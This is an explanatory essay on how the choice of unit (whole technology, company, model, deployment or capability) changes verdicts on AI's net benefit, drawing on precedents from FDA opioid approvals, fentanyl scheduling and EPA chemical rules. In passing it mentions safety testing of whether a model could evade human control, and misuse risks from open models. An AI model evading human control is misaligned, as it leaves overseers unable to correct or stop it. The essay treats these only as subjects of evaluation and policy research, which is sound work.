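# Choosing the unit of analysis when judging whether AI capabilities are net beneficial

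## What a unit of analysis is and how it can change the verdict

Pollsters ask the public whether artificial intelligence (AI) does more good than harm, and legislators and companies answer that question in practice whenever they permit or forbid something. The question has no answer until someone says what "AI" refers to. It could mean the whole technology, one company, one trained model, one of that model's capabilities, or one hospital's use of a chatbot. The unit of analysis is whichever of these is being judged for benefit and harm. Two people who agree on every fact can still reach opposite verdicts if they choose different units. This problem is older than AI, and US rules on drugs, chemicals and exports each use a different unit.

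In opinion surveys, the verdict on AI can vary with the part of life being judged. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 American adults whether AI would do more good or more harm in each of several parts of life. For day-to-day life, 55 per cent expected more harm and 34 per cent more good. For education, the gap widened to 64 against 27. For health care, it almost closed, at 45 against 43, a difference within the poll's margin of error.

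In a later poll, the thing judged stayed the same, but the pollsters changed whose welfare counted. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (ABC News, 2026) reports that 57 per cent of Americans called AI bad for society and 42 per cent called it good, but when asked about themselves personally, 50 per cent called it good and 49 per cent bad. Choosing a unit and choosing whose welfare counts are separate decisions, though people often treat them as one.

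Opinion on AI does not depend only on how pollsters phrase their questions. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, collected five surveys with random samples and found more negative than positive answers in all of them, although the share of positive answers varied a good deal with the options offered. Still, most people who make decisions about AI can only decide about something smaller than AI as a whole.

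### The candidate units

The largest unit is the whole technology, meaning every model, company and use together. The next largest is the company that trains and offers models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that regulation of the most advanced AI should mainly target companies, partly because some risks don't come from any particular model, so inspecting only models would miss them. For example, a developer may guard a powerful algorithmic secret so badly that a foreign government steals it, or may hire someone who sabotages its internal systems.

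"Model" is hard to define. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 policy and technical documents, and found that definitions were often inconsistent about where a model ends and a system begins. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also known as weights) and the architecture needed to run them. They count a component as part of the model if the system needs it to produce outputs, training changes it, and it usually stays fixed after release. Weights pass this test, but a system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives the model before any user types anything) fails because it is text and contains no trained parameters.

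A model is a trained set of weights that turns inputs into outputs, and a system is a model together with its interface, tools, instructions and safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that limits what users can get from the model, such as a filter, monitoring or a check on who the user is. A model family is a group of models that share a design or a training run but differ in size, version or further training. For example, OpenAI's o1 and the much smaller o1-mini, both from 2024, belong to the same family. A deployment is a system put to a particular use, for particular users, under particular conditions. A company that offers the same chatbot to a hospital's doctors and to the general public therefore has two deployments.

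These units roughly nest. A deployment uses a system, the system contains a model, the model belongs to a family, and a company makes the family. A capability is something a model can do, such as finding flaws in software, regardless of who uses it or why. It falls outside this nesting because different models from different companies can share it. Both attackers and defenders use it.

Where one unit ends and another begins can determine who is held responsible. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the maker of the underlying model because components they had added drew out the obscene text. If the court had treated the model and the application as a single unit, it would have had no obvious way to divide the blame.

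Different professions also start from different units by habit. Engineers have traditionally assessed a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on given roads in given weather. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this "downstream" safety. They call most safety work on large general models "upstream". In that work, researchers assess a model apart from any application, asking, for example, whether it could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

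### Judging, measuring and controlling

A unit can play three roles in a decision. It can be the thing judged for benefit and harm, the thing measured, or the thing controlled (licensed, restricted, altered or withdrawn). Regulators and companies often use a different unit for each role, sometimes on purpose.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) sorts the thresholds that could bring an AI developer under regulation into four kinds, based on the developer itself (such as its number of employees), the cost of making a model, the model's test results, or its impact (such as its number of commercial users). Legislators mostly care about what happens when people use the models, but they have mostly measured training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training, and placed the duties on the developer. They are therefore working with three different units,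 judging a mass of uses, measuring a training run, and regulating a company. California's own statute also measures revenue. To count as a "large frontier developer," a company must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

Training compute has a practical advantage over test results and impact as a measure, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Test results are available only once the model exists, and impact becomes visible only after release, which is too late for a rule about, for instance, how the developer should handle training data. But the working group thinks compute predicts risk poorly, in part because it leaves out how a model spreads through the economy, and would use it at most as an easy first filter.

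A remedy can leave a harm in place when it applies to a unit that does not contain the harm. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT because of how OpenAI had collected and processed personal data to train the underlying model, GPT-3.5. OpenAI added disclosures, and the authority let the service return. But this remedy applied to the service rather than the model, so, as Sun and colleagues point out, the personal data may have remained embedded in the model.

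Separating the roles also narrows a dispute about whether safety is a property of the model. In AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question by looking at the model alone. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures the reader to a malicious page or attachment. The email itself is ordinary, and the model never sees the page or attachment, so it could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. The exceptions are outputs that are bad whatever anyone does with them, such as sexual images of children. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or the deployment, and that blanket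 statements either way do not help.

O'Keefe's point is about controlling misuse. The phishing argument is mainly about judging harm, and it holds up well there because the same text can be marketing or fraud, and only its deployment shows which. But misuse doesn't have to be controlled at the point of deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor do want most defences to sit outside the model, in email scanners for example, so some disagreement remains. However, they first listed non-consensual intimate images as an exception to their rule, then withdrew it because a model cannot know whether the person pictured consented. They added that many developers block all nude images anyway and that this is a worthwhile tradeoff. The harm here depends on the use, but blocking the images at the model is still sensible because the legitimate uses lost matter less than they would if the model refused to write email.

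### Net benefit

With the unit fixed, the verdict is a sum. Treat the unit $U$ as the set of uses it covers, and let $A$ be the alternative, meaning what would happen if the unit were absent or different. Then

$$N(U \mid A) = \sum_{i \in U} (b_i - h_i) + I(U)$$

where $b_i$ is the expected benefit of use $i$, $h_i$ is its expected harm, and $I(U)$ stands for interaction effects. Every term counts only the difference from $A$. Net benefit is therefore never a property of a unit on its own. A statement such as "this model does more good than harm" leaves out half of a comparison.

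Interaction effects are harms or benefits that arise only from several units together. Ball and Ramakrishnan give an example with two models held by one developer. The first is a highly capable autonomous agent that lacks any dangerous non-public knowledge of biology. The second is much weaker but has that knowledge. Each might pass a safety review by itself, and the danger comes from someone using them together. A reviewer counts that danger if the unit of analysis is the company, but not if it is the individual model.

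The same thing can happen across deployments. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) discusses monoculture, in which many applications rely on one model and may therefore fail together. The paper's precedent is Meltdown and Spectre, attacks that exposed a huge number of computers because so many had processors with the same weakness. Interaction effects can also be positive, as when one group of users repairs software that another group relies on. In both cases, the net benefit of two units together is not simply the sum of their separate net benefits.

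The formula also relies on the large assumption that every benefit and harm can be measured on a common scale. The law professor Margot Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), warns that risk regulation works best on harms that are easy to count, and tends to overlook other harms and the people who suffer them, who are often already marginalised. Any harm left uncounted enters the sum as zero. Kaminski's second point, which bears on $A$, is that regulators who think in terms of risk usually assume that people will adopt the technology and ask how to fix it. They therefore compare it with a better version of itself, and rule out the alternative of not using it at all before calculating anything.

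### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that a unit adds beyond what people could do with what is already available. Calculating it means making a particular choice of $A$. Kapoor and colleagues brought the term into AI policy in a 2024 paper. They were trying to make sense of a bitter argument over open foundation models, which are general-purpose models whose weights anyone can download. Critics had shown that such models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and defenders replied that the information was already on the internet. The two sides were using different baselines, so their findings did not contradict each other.

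The paper sets out six steps for analysing a kind of misuse. The analyst first names the threat and who would carry it out, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. Next, the analyst presents evidence that open models add to that risk, estimates how easily new defences could cope with the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete.

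They also analysed two cases themselves. They found a low marginal risk for automated detection of software vulnerabilities, since attackers already had tools for the job and defenders could use the models too. The marginal risk was considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open models had made such images easy for non-experts to produce and they foresaw no good defence. The finding on software vulnerabilities applied to the models of early 2024 and rested on an explicit assumption that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence.

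An analyst can measure marginal risk against a hypothetical baseline instead of the world as it is. Kapoor and colleagues allow, for example, a baseline in which the same model is offered only through a company's servers. A marginal risk means little without its baseline, because one model can have a small marginal risk compared with web search and a large one compared with a restricted release, or the reverse if the restrictions are easy to get past.

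Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework has no way to weigh marginal benefits against marginal risks, and that it leaves out what is lost by not releasing a model. Both limits matter for any verdict on net benefit. Evaluators have also been slow to adopt the framework's approach. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models. It adds that a comparison at release cannot settle how much harm will follow, because others can later weaken a model's safety protections through further training.

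### A worked example

Suppose a company has one model that is good at finding software flaws and offers it in three deployments. The numbers below are invented and use an arbitrary scale. For now, the point of comparison is a world without the model or anything like it.

| Deployment | Benefit | Harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted defenders | 100 | 5 | +95 |
| Ordinary programmers | 60 | 20 | +40 |
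| Anonymous users | 10 | 90 | −80 |
| All three together | 170 | 115 | +55 |

Someone who takes the model as the unit gets +55 and approves it. Someone who takes the deployment as the unit, using the same table, approves two and rejects the third, for a net of +135. The first verdict is correct in that the world is better with the model than without it, but judging the model as a whole hides the option of rejecting only the third deployment, which would add 80.

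That option exists only if the company can control each deployment separately. If it has published the weights, anyone can run the model and nobody can recall the copies, so the anonymous users get access along with the defenders. The choice is then between +55 and nothing, and +135 is no longer available. The right level of detail for the judgment therefore depends partly on what anyone can control separately.

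A loss of 70 that no single deployment causes would lower the total from +55 to −15. Such a loss might arise if the model overlooks one class of flaw and, because defenders and programmers everywhere rely on it, the same hole stays open in a lot of software at once. The rows of the table would not change, so an auditor who assessed the deployments one by one would still report +95, +40 and −80. Closing the anonymous deployment would bring the total back above zero, to between +65 and +135, depending on how much of the shared loss that removed.

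Leaving that loss aside again, we can change the alternative by assuming that a rival company has a similar model, and that the anonymous users would use it to do 80 per cent of what they do now, good and bad. Only a fifth of the −80 is then due to this model's third deployment, so its marginal net is −16. Closing that deployment is still right, but the gain is 16 rather than 80. If checking users' identities harms the honest ones by more than 16, the checks are no longer worth doing.

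This discount applies to benefits as well as harms. If the rival could replace 80 per cent of all three deployments, their marginal nets would be +19, +8 and −16, for a total of just +11. If the rival instead serves defenders and programmers but refuses anonymous users, the marginal nets are +19, +8 and −80. These sum to −53, so a model that looked clearly worth having does more harm than good. An analyst who calculated marginal risk but not marginal benefit would miss this.

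One objection to the −16 is that the rival can make the same calculation, so each company finds its own contribution small while the anonymous users carry on as before. Both calculations are correct. If one company closes its anonymous deployment, the harm falls by 16, and if the other then does the same, the remaining 64 goes too. Neither company counts the full 80 because each takes itself as the unit and treats the other's behavior as fixed. A legislator who can bind both should take the pair as the unit and compare the current situation with one in which neither company serves anonymous users.

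The numbers are made up, but the two errors they illustrate are general. A unit that is too broad hides a bad part in the aggregate, as the +55 hides the −80. A unit that is too narrow leaves out effects between it and other units, which can make the verdict too favourable or too harsh. Overlooking an interaction effect usually makes a deployment look safer than it is, while overlooking substitution makes closing that deployment look more useful than it would be.

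## Drug approval: one product for one indication, and what it missed about opioids

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States, and the unit it judges is small. It approves a product, in a particular form and at particular doses, for an indication (the disease or condition the product is for). Approval does not cover the molecule itself, so a company that wants to sell the same molecule as a slow-release tablet, or for a second disease, has to apply again. The FDA also starts from intended use when it decides whether AI software counts as a medical device.

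### From the laboratory to the label

A company first tests a compound in the laboratory and in animals, then applies to test it in people. Trials may start after 30 days unless the FDA objects. In phase 1, researchers usually give the drug to a few volunteers, often healthy ones, to see how the body handles it. In phase 2 they look for the right dose in patients with the condition, and in phase 3 they test the drug on hundreds or thousands of patients. The company runs the trials, so it largely decides which patients take part and for how long. It then submits the data with a proposed label, and FDA staff normally have ten months to review both. According to the National Academies' *Pain Management and the Opioid Epidemic* (2017), written by an expert committee the FDA had asked for advice, the agency traditionally wanted two well-controlled trials, each convincing on its own. By the time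 of the report, it was approving about a third of drugs based on one.

The law requires a drug to be safe and effective under the conditions of use in its label. Since any drug can harm someone, the FDA takes "safe" to mean that the benefits outweigh the risks. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) explains how reviewers reach that judgment. They fill in a table with rows for the condition, the treatments patients already have, the drug's benefits, and its risks and any means of managing them. In each row, they put the evidence and its uncertainties in one column and their conclusions in another. They then write an overall verdict in words. Because the verdict isn't a numerical sum, reviewers don't have to convert benefits and harms to a common scale, but it is hard for an outsider to check how much weight each item received.

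Reviewers judge the drug against the alternative described in the first two rows. The FDA may accept grave risks in a drug for a deadly disease with no other treatment, but would refuse the same risks in a preventive drug for healthy people. The FDA can also narrow the unit of analysis. If a drug does more harm than good in a broad group of patients, reviewers may still find a subgroup or a lower dose for which the benefits outweigh the harms, and write the label accordingly. When nobody can tell in advance which patients would benefit, the FDA may refuse a drug that some patients would accept knowing the risks.

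Thalidomide shows why a small unit of analysis is useful. Around 1960, doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness, and it caused severe malformations in roughly 10,000 children. The United States largely escaped because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking the company for better safety data. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, and in 2006 for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The drug was still just as dangerous to a fetus, but it now treated serious diseases, and the manufacturer had to register doctors, pharmacies and patients and require contraception and pregnancy tests. If the FDA had been able to give only one verdict for all uses of the drug, it would have had to choose between protecting unborn children and treating people with myeloma.

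An indication restricts what a company may advertise, but doctors may generally prescribe an approved drug for other conditions, which is called off-label use. Between 1998 and 2006, American doctors prescribed thalidomide mostly for cancer, which was not yet on the label. The FDA had judged only one use of thalidomide, but it attached the pregnancy rules to the product. The rules therefore applied to every prescription, whatever the diagnosis, and still protected the cancer patients' children.

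### OxyContin in 1995

On 12 December 1995 the FDA approved OxyContin, Purdue Pharma's slow-release tablet of oxycodone. Oxycodone is an opioid, a painkiller that acts on the same brain receptors as morphine and heroin. The evidence of benefit came from short trials. In one, 133 patients with chronic pain took either the drug or a placebo for two weeks. In another, researchers compared single doses in 182 patients. Thirty years later, the FDA conceded in a press release that it had approved OxyContin without study data supporting long-term use in many of the groups who went on to take it.

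The reviewers considered the risk of abuse. According to the FDA, they relied partly on the record of MS Contin, a slow-release morphine tablet that doctors had used since 1987 without significant reports of abuse. In a memo, the FDA notes that OxyContin had no design features to deter abuse, and that its label warned that crushed or chewed tablets could release a toxic dose. So the agency knew that crushing a tablet defeated the slow release, but it says it had no reason to expect that large numbers of people would crush tablets to swallow or snort the powder.

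As a tablet, MS Contin was a reasonable comparison for OxyContin, but the two drugs soon had different uses. According to an FDA chronology, doctors before the 1990s used opioids mainly for acute pain and cancer pain. Purdue promoted OxyContin for chronic non-cancer pain, and sales rose from $48 million to more than $1 billion. The National Academies call this promotion a strong contributor to the later rise in misuse and deaths. MS Contin's good record was weak evidence about OxyContin's effects in a much larger and different group of patients.

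Prescribing also depends on what patients ask for. The National Academies describe an experiment in which doctors watched videos of actors playing patients with sciatica-like symptoms. When the actor asked for oxycodone, 19.8 per cent of doctors prescribed it, compared with 1 per cent when the actor named no drug. Once patients have heard of a drug, the conditions of use on its label are only one influence on who gets it.

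### What lay outside the review

Clinical trials follow patients who take their own tablets under supervision, so they are unlikely to record a patient who sells half the bottle (which regulators call diversion) or a teenager who finds the rest in a bathroom cabinet. They will also miss someone who switches to heroin two years later. In one survey cited by the National Academies, about three-quarters of people who had used heroin in the past year had misused prescription opioids first. Because that figure covers only people who used heroin, it does not show what share of people who misuse prescription opioids go on to heroin.

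Approving one opioid also affects deaths from others. The committee imagined a new formulation that would cause 500 overdose deaths a year but prevent 5,000 by drawing people away from other opioids. A review that counted only deaths among its users would miss the net saving of 4,500 lives a year. In a second example, drug B is safer than drug C in a trial, but approving C would save more lives because it would displace a dangerous product already on the market, while B would sell mainly to people who were never likely to become addicted.

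Opana ER was an opioid tablet designed to be harder to abuse. In June 2017 the FDA asked its manufacturer to withdraw it because the agency was concerned that users had switched to injecting the drug as a result of the design, followed by outbreaks of HIV and hepatitis C.

The death toll is enormous, but it is hard to assign to any one approval. Announcing new labels in 2025, the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, spoke of "almost one million Americans" killed during the opioid epidemic. McAninch (2025), in *Regulatory Background and the Evolving Opioid Landscape*, gives provisional estimates of 83,140 opioid deaths in the year to December 2023 and 58,632 in the year to October 2024. Parker (2026), in *Supporting Patients Prescribed Opioids in the Era of “Fentanyl Free America”*, puts the fall in deaths at about 50 per cent between the peak in June 2023 and January 2026, and attributes 85 to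 90 per cent of opioid deaths to synthetic opioids, mainly illegally made fentanyl and its chemical relatives.

These totals combine deaths from prescribed tablets, heroin and illegal fentanyl, so they do not measure the harm done by approved products, let alone by OxyContin. To estimate how many of the later deaths to attribute to OxyContin's 1995 approval, we would need to know how many of the people who died would have started on opioids without it.

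### What the 2017 report wanted the FDA to count

The National Academies committee thought that judging one product at a time worked well for most drugs. Nearly all the important effects of a statin, for example, are on the person taking it. But for opioids, the committee asked the FDA to weigh pain relief, addiction and death among patients together with effects on their households and communities, including crime and unemployment. It also wanted the agency to count diversion, people switching to heroin, infections from injecting, and the effect of each decision on the legal and illegal markets for all other opioids. It wanted particular regions and groups considered separately, because a decision that is good for the country might be bad for a state with established trafficking routes.

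Under this scheme, the FDA still approves or refuses individual products, but it judges each one by what happens when it is added to a market already full of opioids. The committee accepted that much of the necessary data was poor or did not exist. It wanted the FDA to use the available data and eventually build a mathematical model of the whole opioid system. It also suggested a common measure such as the quality-adjusted life year, which combines how long people live with how healthy they are.

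The committee also recommended a review of every opioid already on the market. The precedent was a review in the 1960s and 1970s of drugs approved between 1938 and 1962. That review found more than 300 products ineffective for every indication on their labels and led to their withdrawal. The committee expected some opioids to fail a similar review.

The FDA accepted the general idea. Pain News Network's *FDA Study Calls for More Aggressive Opioid Regulation* quotes then-commissioner Scott Gottlieb as saying he was encouraged that many of the recommendations were in areas where the agency had already made commitments. In the 2018 SUPPORT Act, Congress recognised that the FDA may include misuse and abuse in its benefit-risk assessments of controlled drugs. Draft guidance from 2019, which the FDA quotes in its 2023 general guidance, said that reviewers of opioids consider misuse, addiction,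 accidental exposure and overdose "for both patients and others".

The FDA considered requiring new opioids to be safer than existing ones, but concluded that it needed new authority from Congress, according to the Pink Sheet's *OxyContin Abuse-Deterrent Postmarketing Data Are In. Now What?*. Without such a rule, a company can win approval by showing that its drug works better than a placebo. The makers of Zohydro ER, a slow-release hydrocodone, did this in a trial only of people with lower back pain, although doctors might also prescribe it for cancer or arthritis. Many opioids could each pass such a test without anyone deciding whether the country needed another one.

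### Measures for the whole class

Many of the FDA's measures since 2012 have applied to all opioid painkillers or to a large group of them. McAninch recounts that the agency began in 2012 by making manufacturers of long-acting opioids offer training to prescribers, and extended this in 2018 to all opioids for use outside hospital. It aligned the most prominent warnings across the class in 2016 and later added advice on reducing doses gradually and on naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses. The FDA (2023) explained that further label changes that year were partly meant to reduce unnecessary prescribing. In 2024 the agency required manufacturers to make prepaid envelopes available for returning unused tablets. The envelopes address harm to the household directly by getting leftover tablets out of the house.

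The National Academies found little evidence that the earliest of these measures, the 2012 training, had changed prescribing or reduced harm.

In July 2025 the FDA ordered new labels for all opioid painkillers. The FDA (2025) removed the phrase "extended treatment period" from the labels' description of use, because readers could take it to mean that evidence supported using opioids indefinitely. The new labels must also include estimates from two large studies of long-term users, which the FDA had required manufacturers to carry out. In the first study, over 12 months, about 1 to 6 per cent of patients newly met the criteria for addiction. About 9 per cent newly abused their prescription opioids, meaning they took them for a psychological or physical effect rather than for treatment, and 22 per cent misused them, for example by taking more than the doctor prescribed.

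In the second study, an estimated 1.5 to 4 per cent of patients overdosed within five years, and about 17 per cent of first overdoses were fatal. Researchers lost track of about 80 per cent of the patients, which may have biased the results in ways that are hard to gauge. The FDA has also required a randomised trial to compare the benefits and risks of long-term use.

Worst Pills, Best Pills (2026), a consumer newsletter on drug safety, complained that the changes fell short of what the FDA should have required and were still not fully in force in January 2026. The changes were also limited by the choice of subjects. The FDA had widened the unit from one product to the whole class, but both studies enrolled people with prescriptions, so the new numbers on the labels still leave out relatives who take a patient's tablets and strangers who buy them.

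### Whether patients should answer for illegal use

Many people in pain object to counting such harms at all. Patients who take their tablets as prescribed aren't selling them to others, and most opioid deaths now involve fentanyl that did not come from a pharmacy. If the FDA refuses to approve a drug because other people would abuse it, these patients go without relief.

There is evidence that restricting opioids can hurt patients. McAninch notes that some prescribing guidelines became fixed limits, after which doctors abruptly cut doses or dismissed patients. The FDA warns that sudden dose reductions have led to serious withdrawal symptoms, uncontrolled pain and suicide. Prescriptions for hydrocodone combination products fell substantially when the government tightened the rules on them in 2014, but three years later the National Academies could not tell whether people's health had improved.

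One reply is that the FDA already counts harm to bystanders when it judges other drugs. In 2009 it learned that children had suffered serious side effects after touching skin an adult had treated with testosterone gel. It required a boxed warning and better instructions, solely to protect people who were not patients. It has also counted misuse by patients. When it planned to remove high-dose prescription products containing acetaminophen (paracetamol) from the market, it cited an estimated 56,000 emergency visits and 456 deaths a year from overdoses, many of them accidental.

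A regulator can also count a harm without blaming the patient for it or making the patient bear the burden of preventing it. A regulator who counts diversion might still approve the drug and require safer packaging, or restrict advertising. The 2017 committee's list also included the pain that would go untreated if the FDA refused a drug, so a patient's loss counts against refusal.

The objection is right about one common mistake, which is to blame a new tablet for a share of all the deaths now caused by illegal fentanyl. The assessment should count only the change in deaths the tablet would cause. That change might be small, and deaths would fall if the tablet mainly replaced something worse.

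### Antibiotic resistance

Antibiotics harm people other than the patient even when everyone follows the label. Each use of an antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria and leaves resistant ones to multiply and spread to other people. One course of treatment adds almost nothing to resistance, and a trial of a few thousand patients lasting some weeks would not detect the harm. Resistance to one drug can also make related drugs less effective, including some that the FDA approved decades earlier.

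Farmers have given antibiotics to livestock to speed their growth as well as to treat disease. In 1977 the FDA announced that it intended to withdraw approval for using penicillin and tetracycline in livestock production. According to the National Academies, the agency then spent decades struggling to prove that this use endangered people. In 2003 it changed its approach to the burden of proof. It still lacked full proof of danger but could not conclude that the practice was safe, so it told companies applying to sell new antibiotics for animals to show "reasonable certainty of no harm to human health."

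Since 2003, the FDA has used the labels on human antibiotics to advise doctors, at least four times per label, to prescribe the drugs only when they strongly suspect a bacterial infection. The agency thus recognised resistance as a harm of the whole class, but left doctors to act on it one patient at a time. A doctor with a sick patient has good reason to prescribe if there is any real chance that the drug will help, because the patient gets the benefit while everyone shares the harm.

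### Controlling fentanyl's relatives as a class

US law on controlled drugs has gone further towards judging drugs by class. The Controlled Substances Act sorts drugs into five schedules. Schedule I, which includes heroin, is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. Schedule II, which includes oxycodone and fentanyl, is for drugs that also have a high potential for abuse but have medical uses. The FDA and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) traditionally decide on one drug at a time, after considering eight factors that include its pharmacology, its pattern of abuse and the risk to public health.

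Rescheduling a drug can be slow. A doctor petitioned the DEA in 1999 to move hydrocodone combination products from Schedule III to Schedule II. The FDA reviewed the proposal in 2008, considered that doctors might switch to oxycodone and that patients might get too little pain relief, and recommended against the change. The DEA made it in 2014. The DEA can also put a dangerous new substance in Schedule I temporarily, and it did this for more than 35 synthetic drugs between 2002 and 2017. But each order covered only the substances it named, so a chemist could alter the fentanyl molecule slightly and produce something that was not on the list. Prosecutors could still bring a case under an older law on drug analogues, but they had to prove each time that the new substance was similar enough to a listed one.

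In 2018 the DEA temporarily placed a whole class of fentanyl-related substances in Schedule I, and Congress made this permanent with the HALT Fentanyl Act of 2025. The Act defines the class by chemical structure. The class includes any substance that differs from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of change at specified parts of the molecule, such as replacing one of its rings with another. A substance is covered even if nobody has tested or made it. Regulators of industrial chemicals also choose between judging substances one at a time and in groups.

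The case for the law is that fentanyl's relatives can kill in tiny amounts, and if a regulator waits for evidence on each one, that evidence will often come from deaths. A class rule also removes the legal advantage of inventing new variants. Encounters with new fentanyl-related substances fell after the 2018 order. But total opioid deaths did not peak until 2023, because traffickers could still sell fentanyl itself, and some have turned to nitazenes, a group of potent opioids with a different structure. The rule can discourage traffickers from switching to new variants of fentanyl without reducing the total harm from opioids.

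Researchers who opposed permanent scheduling argued that a drug's chemical structure is an imperfect guide to its effects. Naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, is a close chemical relative of oxymorphone, the opioid in Opana ER. Federal scientists tested a small sample of the fentanyl class and found some members with little or no opioid activity and at least one that appeared to block opioid receptors, as naloxone does. Sufentanil, which anaesthetists use in surgery, also fits the Act's structural definition and is exempt only because it was already in Schedule II.

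Schedule I makes research harder because scientists need special registration and storage. The Act simplifies registration for some scientists, but it omits the faster route out of Schedule I that the Biden administration proposed in 2021 for substances that turn out not to be dangerous. According to the National Academies, drugs are very rarely moved to a less restrictive schedule by the ordinary procedure. Trafficking in any member of the class, active or not, can carry a long mandatory prison sentence.

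Such an exit would matter because one kind of mistake is harder to notice than the other. Coroners will eventually find a deadly variant that the government failed to control. But if researchers avoid a controlled variant because of the paperwork, nobody will know that it could have become a better antidote.

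## Methylene chloride: one verdict per chemical or one per use

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates most industrial and household chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976. One chemical can have dozens of uses. In 2020 the EPA gave a separate verdict on each use of the solvent methylene chloride. In 2022, using the same scientific evaluation, it gave a single verdict on the chemical as a whole. A federal appeals court rejected the single verdict in September 2026.

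### A law that left the unit open

Under the original act, the EPA weighed a chemical's dangers and the cost of restricting it in one step, and had to choose the least burdensome restriction that would work. In 1991 the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals threw out most of the agency's ban on asbestos, partly because it had not shown that milder measures would fail. After that, the EPA rarely tried to restrict a chemical already on the market.

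Congress rewrote the act in 2016 and split the decision in two. The EPA first carries out a risk evaluation to decide whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk to health or the environment "under the conditions of use". It must not consider costs or other nonrisk factors at this stage, as it acknowledged in a 2022 notice about methylene chloride. If it finds an unreasonable risk, it must write a rule restricting the chemical "to the extent necessary" to end that risk. The Second Circuit quoted this requirement in *Labor Council v. EPA*, an earlier case about the same solvent. The EPA considers costs and benefits only when it chooses the restrictions.

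The EPA counts only harms in the first stage, so a chemical it finds to pose an unreasonable risk may still do far more good than harm.

A condition of use is one way a chemical is made, processed, distributed, used or disposed of, such as importing a solvent or using it in a laboratory. The EPA decides where one condition of use ends and the next begins, and that choice can affect the result. If it splits a use in two, each part may involve less exposure than the whole.

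The act can be read to support either unit. The EPA has to decide whether "a chemical substance" presents an unreasonable risk, which suggests one answer per chemical. But it has to decide this under the conditions of use, which could mean all of them together or each one separately. The section on remedies refers to making, processing, distributing, using and disposing of a chemical, and to "any combination of such activities", so Congress evidently expected some risks to come from several activities at once. But if the EPA may restrict a chemical only as far as necessary, it needs to know which activities cause the risk.

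### Fifty-three verdicts become one

Methylene chloride is a fast-evaporating liquid that dissolves paint and glue. In a closed room, such as a bathroom where someone is stripping a bathtub, its vapour can quickly make people unconscious and kill them. In *Court’s methylene chloride decision leaves public health in danger*, written for the campaign group Toxic-Free Future, Hitchcock (2026) says the EPA has known for decades that the solvent can also cause cancer and damage the brain. In 2019 the agency banned it in consumer paint removers, but the ban did not cover its other uses.

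The full evaluation followed in June 2020. *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that it covered 53 conditions of use. The EPA found no unreasonable risk to the environment, but it found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of the 53 uses. The other six were manufacture in the United States, use as an ingredient in making other chemicals, recycling, distribution, laboratory work and disposal. A finding of no unreasonable risk ends the federal process for that use and can prevent states from imposing their own restrictions.

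Environmental groups objected to what the agency had left out. In comments on the draft evaluation, the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF 2019) complained that the EPA was using scientific uncertainty as an excuse for not accounting for combined exposures. After publication, EDF (2020) accused the agency of ignoring every exposure of the general public. The EPA had reasoned that it could disregard any release of the solvent that another law it administers might cover, such as the one on air pollution.

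Other groups sued the EPA, asking a court to order a new evaluation covering the full range of exposures, particularly those of workers and people living near facilities that use or store the solvent (NRDC, *Neighbors for Environmental Justice, et al. v. EPA, et al. (Methylene Chloride)*). The EPA then reviewed its findings and, in November 2022, replaced them with a single finding that methylene chloride, "as a whole chemical substance", presented an unreasonable risk (EPA 2022).

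But the agency did not redo the underlying science. It kept a separate risk estimate for each use and did not add exposures together. In 2022 it changed only one assumption from 2020. It no longer assumed that workers wore suitable personal protective equipment, such as respirators and gloves. Without that assumption, five of the six uses it had cleared contributed to the unreasonable risk, with distribution the only exception.

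The increase from 47 risky uses to 52 came from the assumption about equipment, not from the change of unit. The EPA could have changed that assumption and still issued 53 verdicts. The change of unit removed the legal standing of the separate "no" verdicts. The plaintiffs had wanted the agency to measure more exposures, but it instead passed a different kind of judgment on those it had already measured.

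### The 2024 rule

The EPA issued its rule in the spring of 2024. *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026) reports that the agency prohibited 40 of the 53 conditions of use and allowed 13 commercial or industrial ones under strict controls. The rule limited the solvent in the air of those workplaces to an average of 2 parts per million over eight hours and 16 over any 15 minutes. The limits set by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, were 25 and 125.

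Although the EPA had judged the chemical as a whole, it still regulated one use at a time. The permitted uses included making refrigerants, making parts for electric-car batteries and stripping paint from critical aircraft components. For these uses, the agency considered what society would lose from a ban, as the act allows at the second stage. Laboratories could also keep using the solvent but now had to meet the new exposure limits, even though four years earlier the EPA had found no unreasonable risk in laboratory work.

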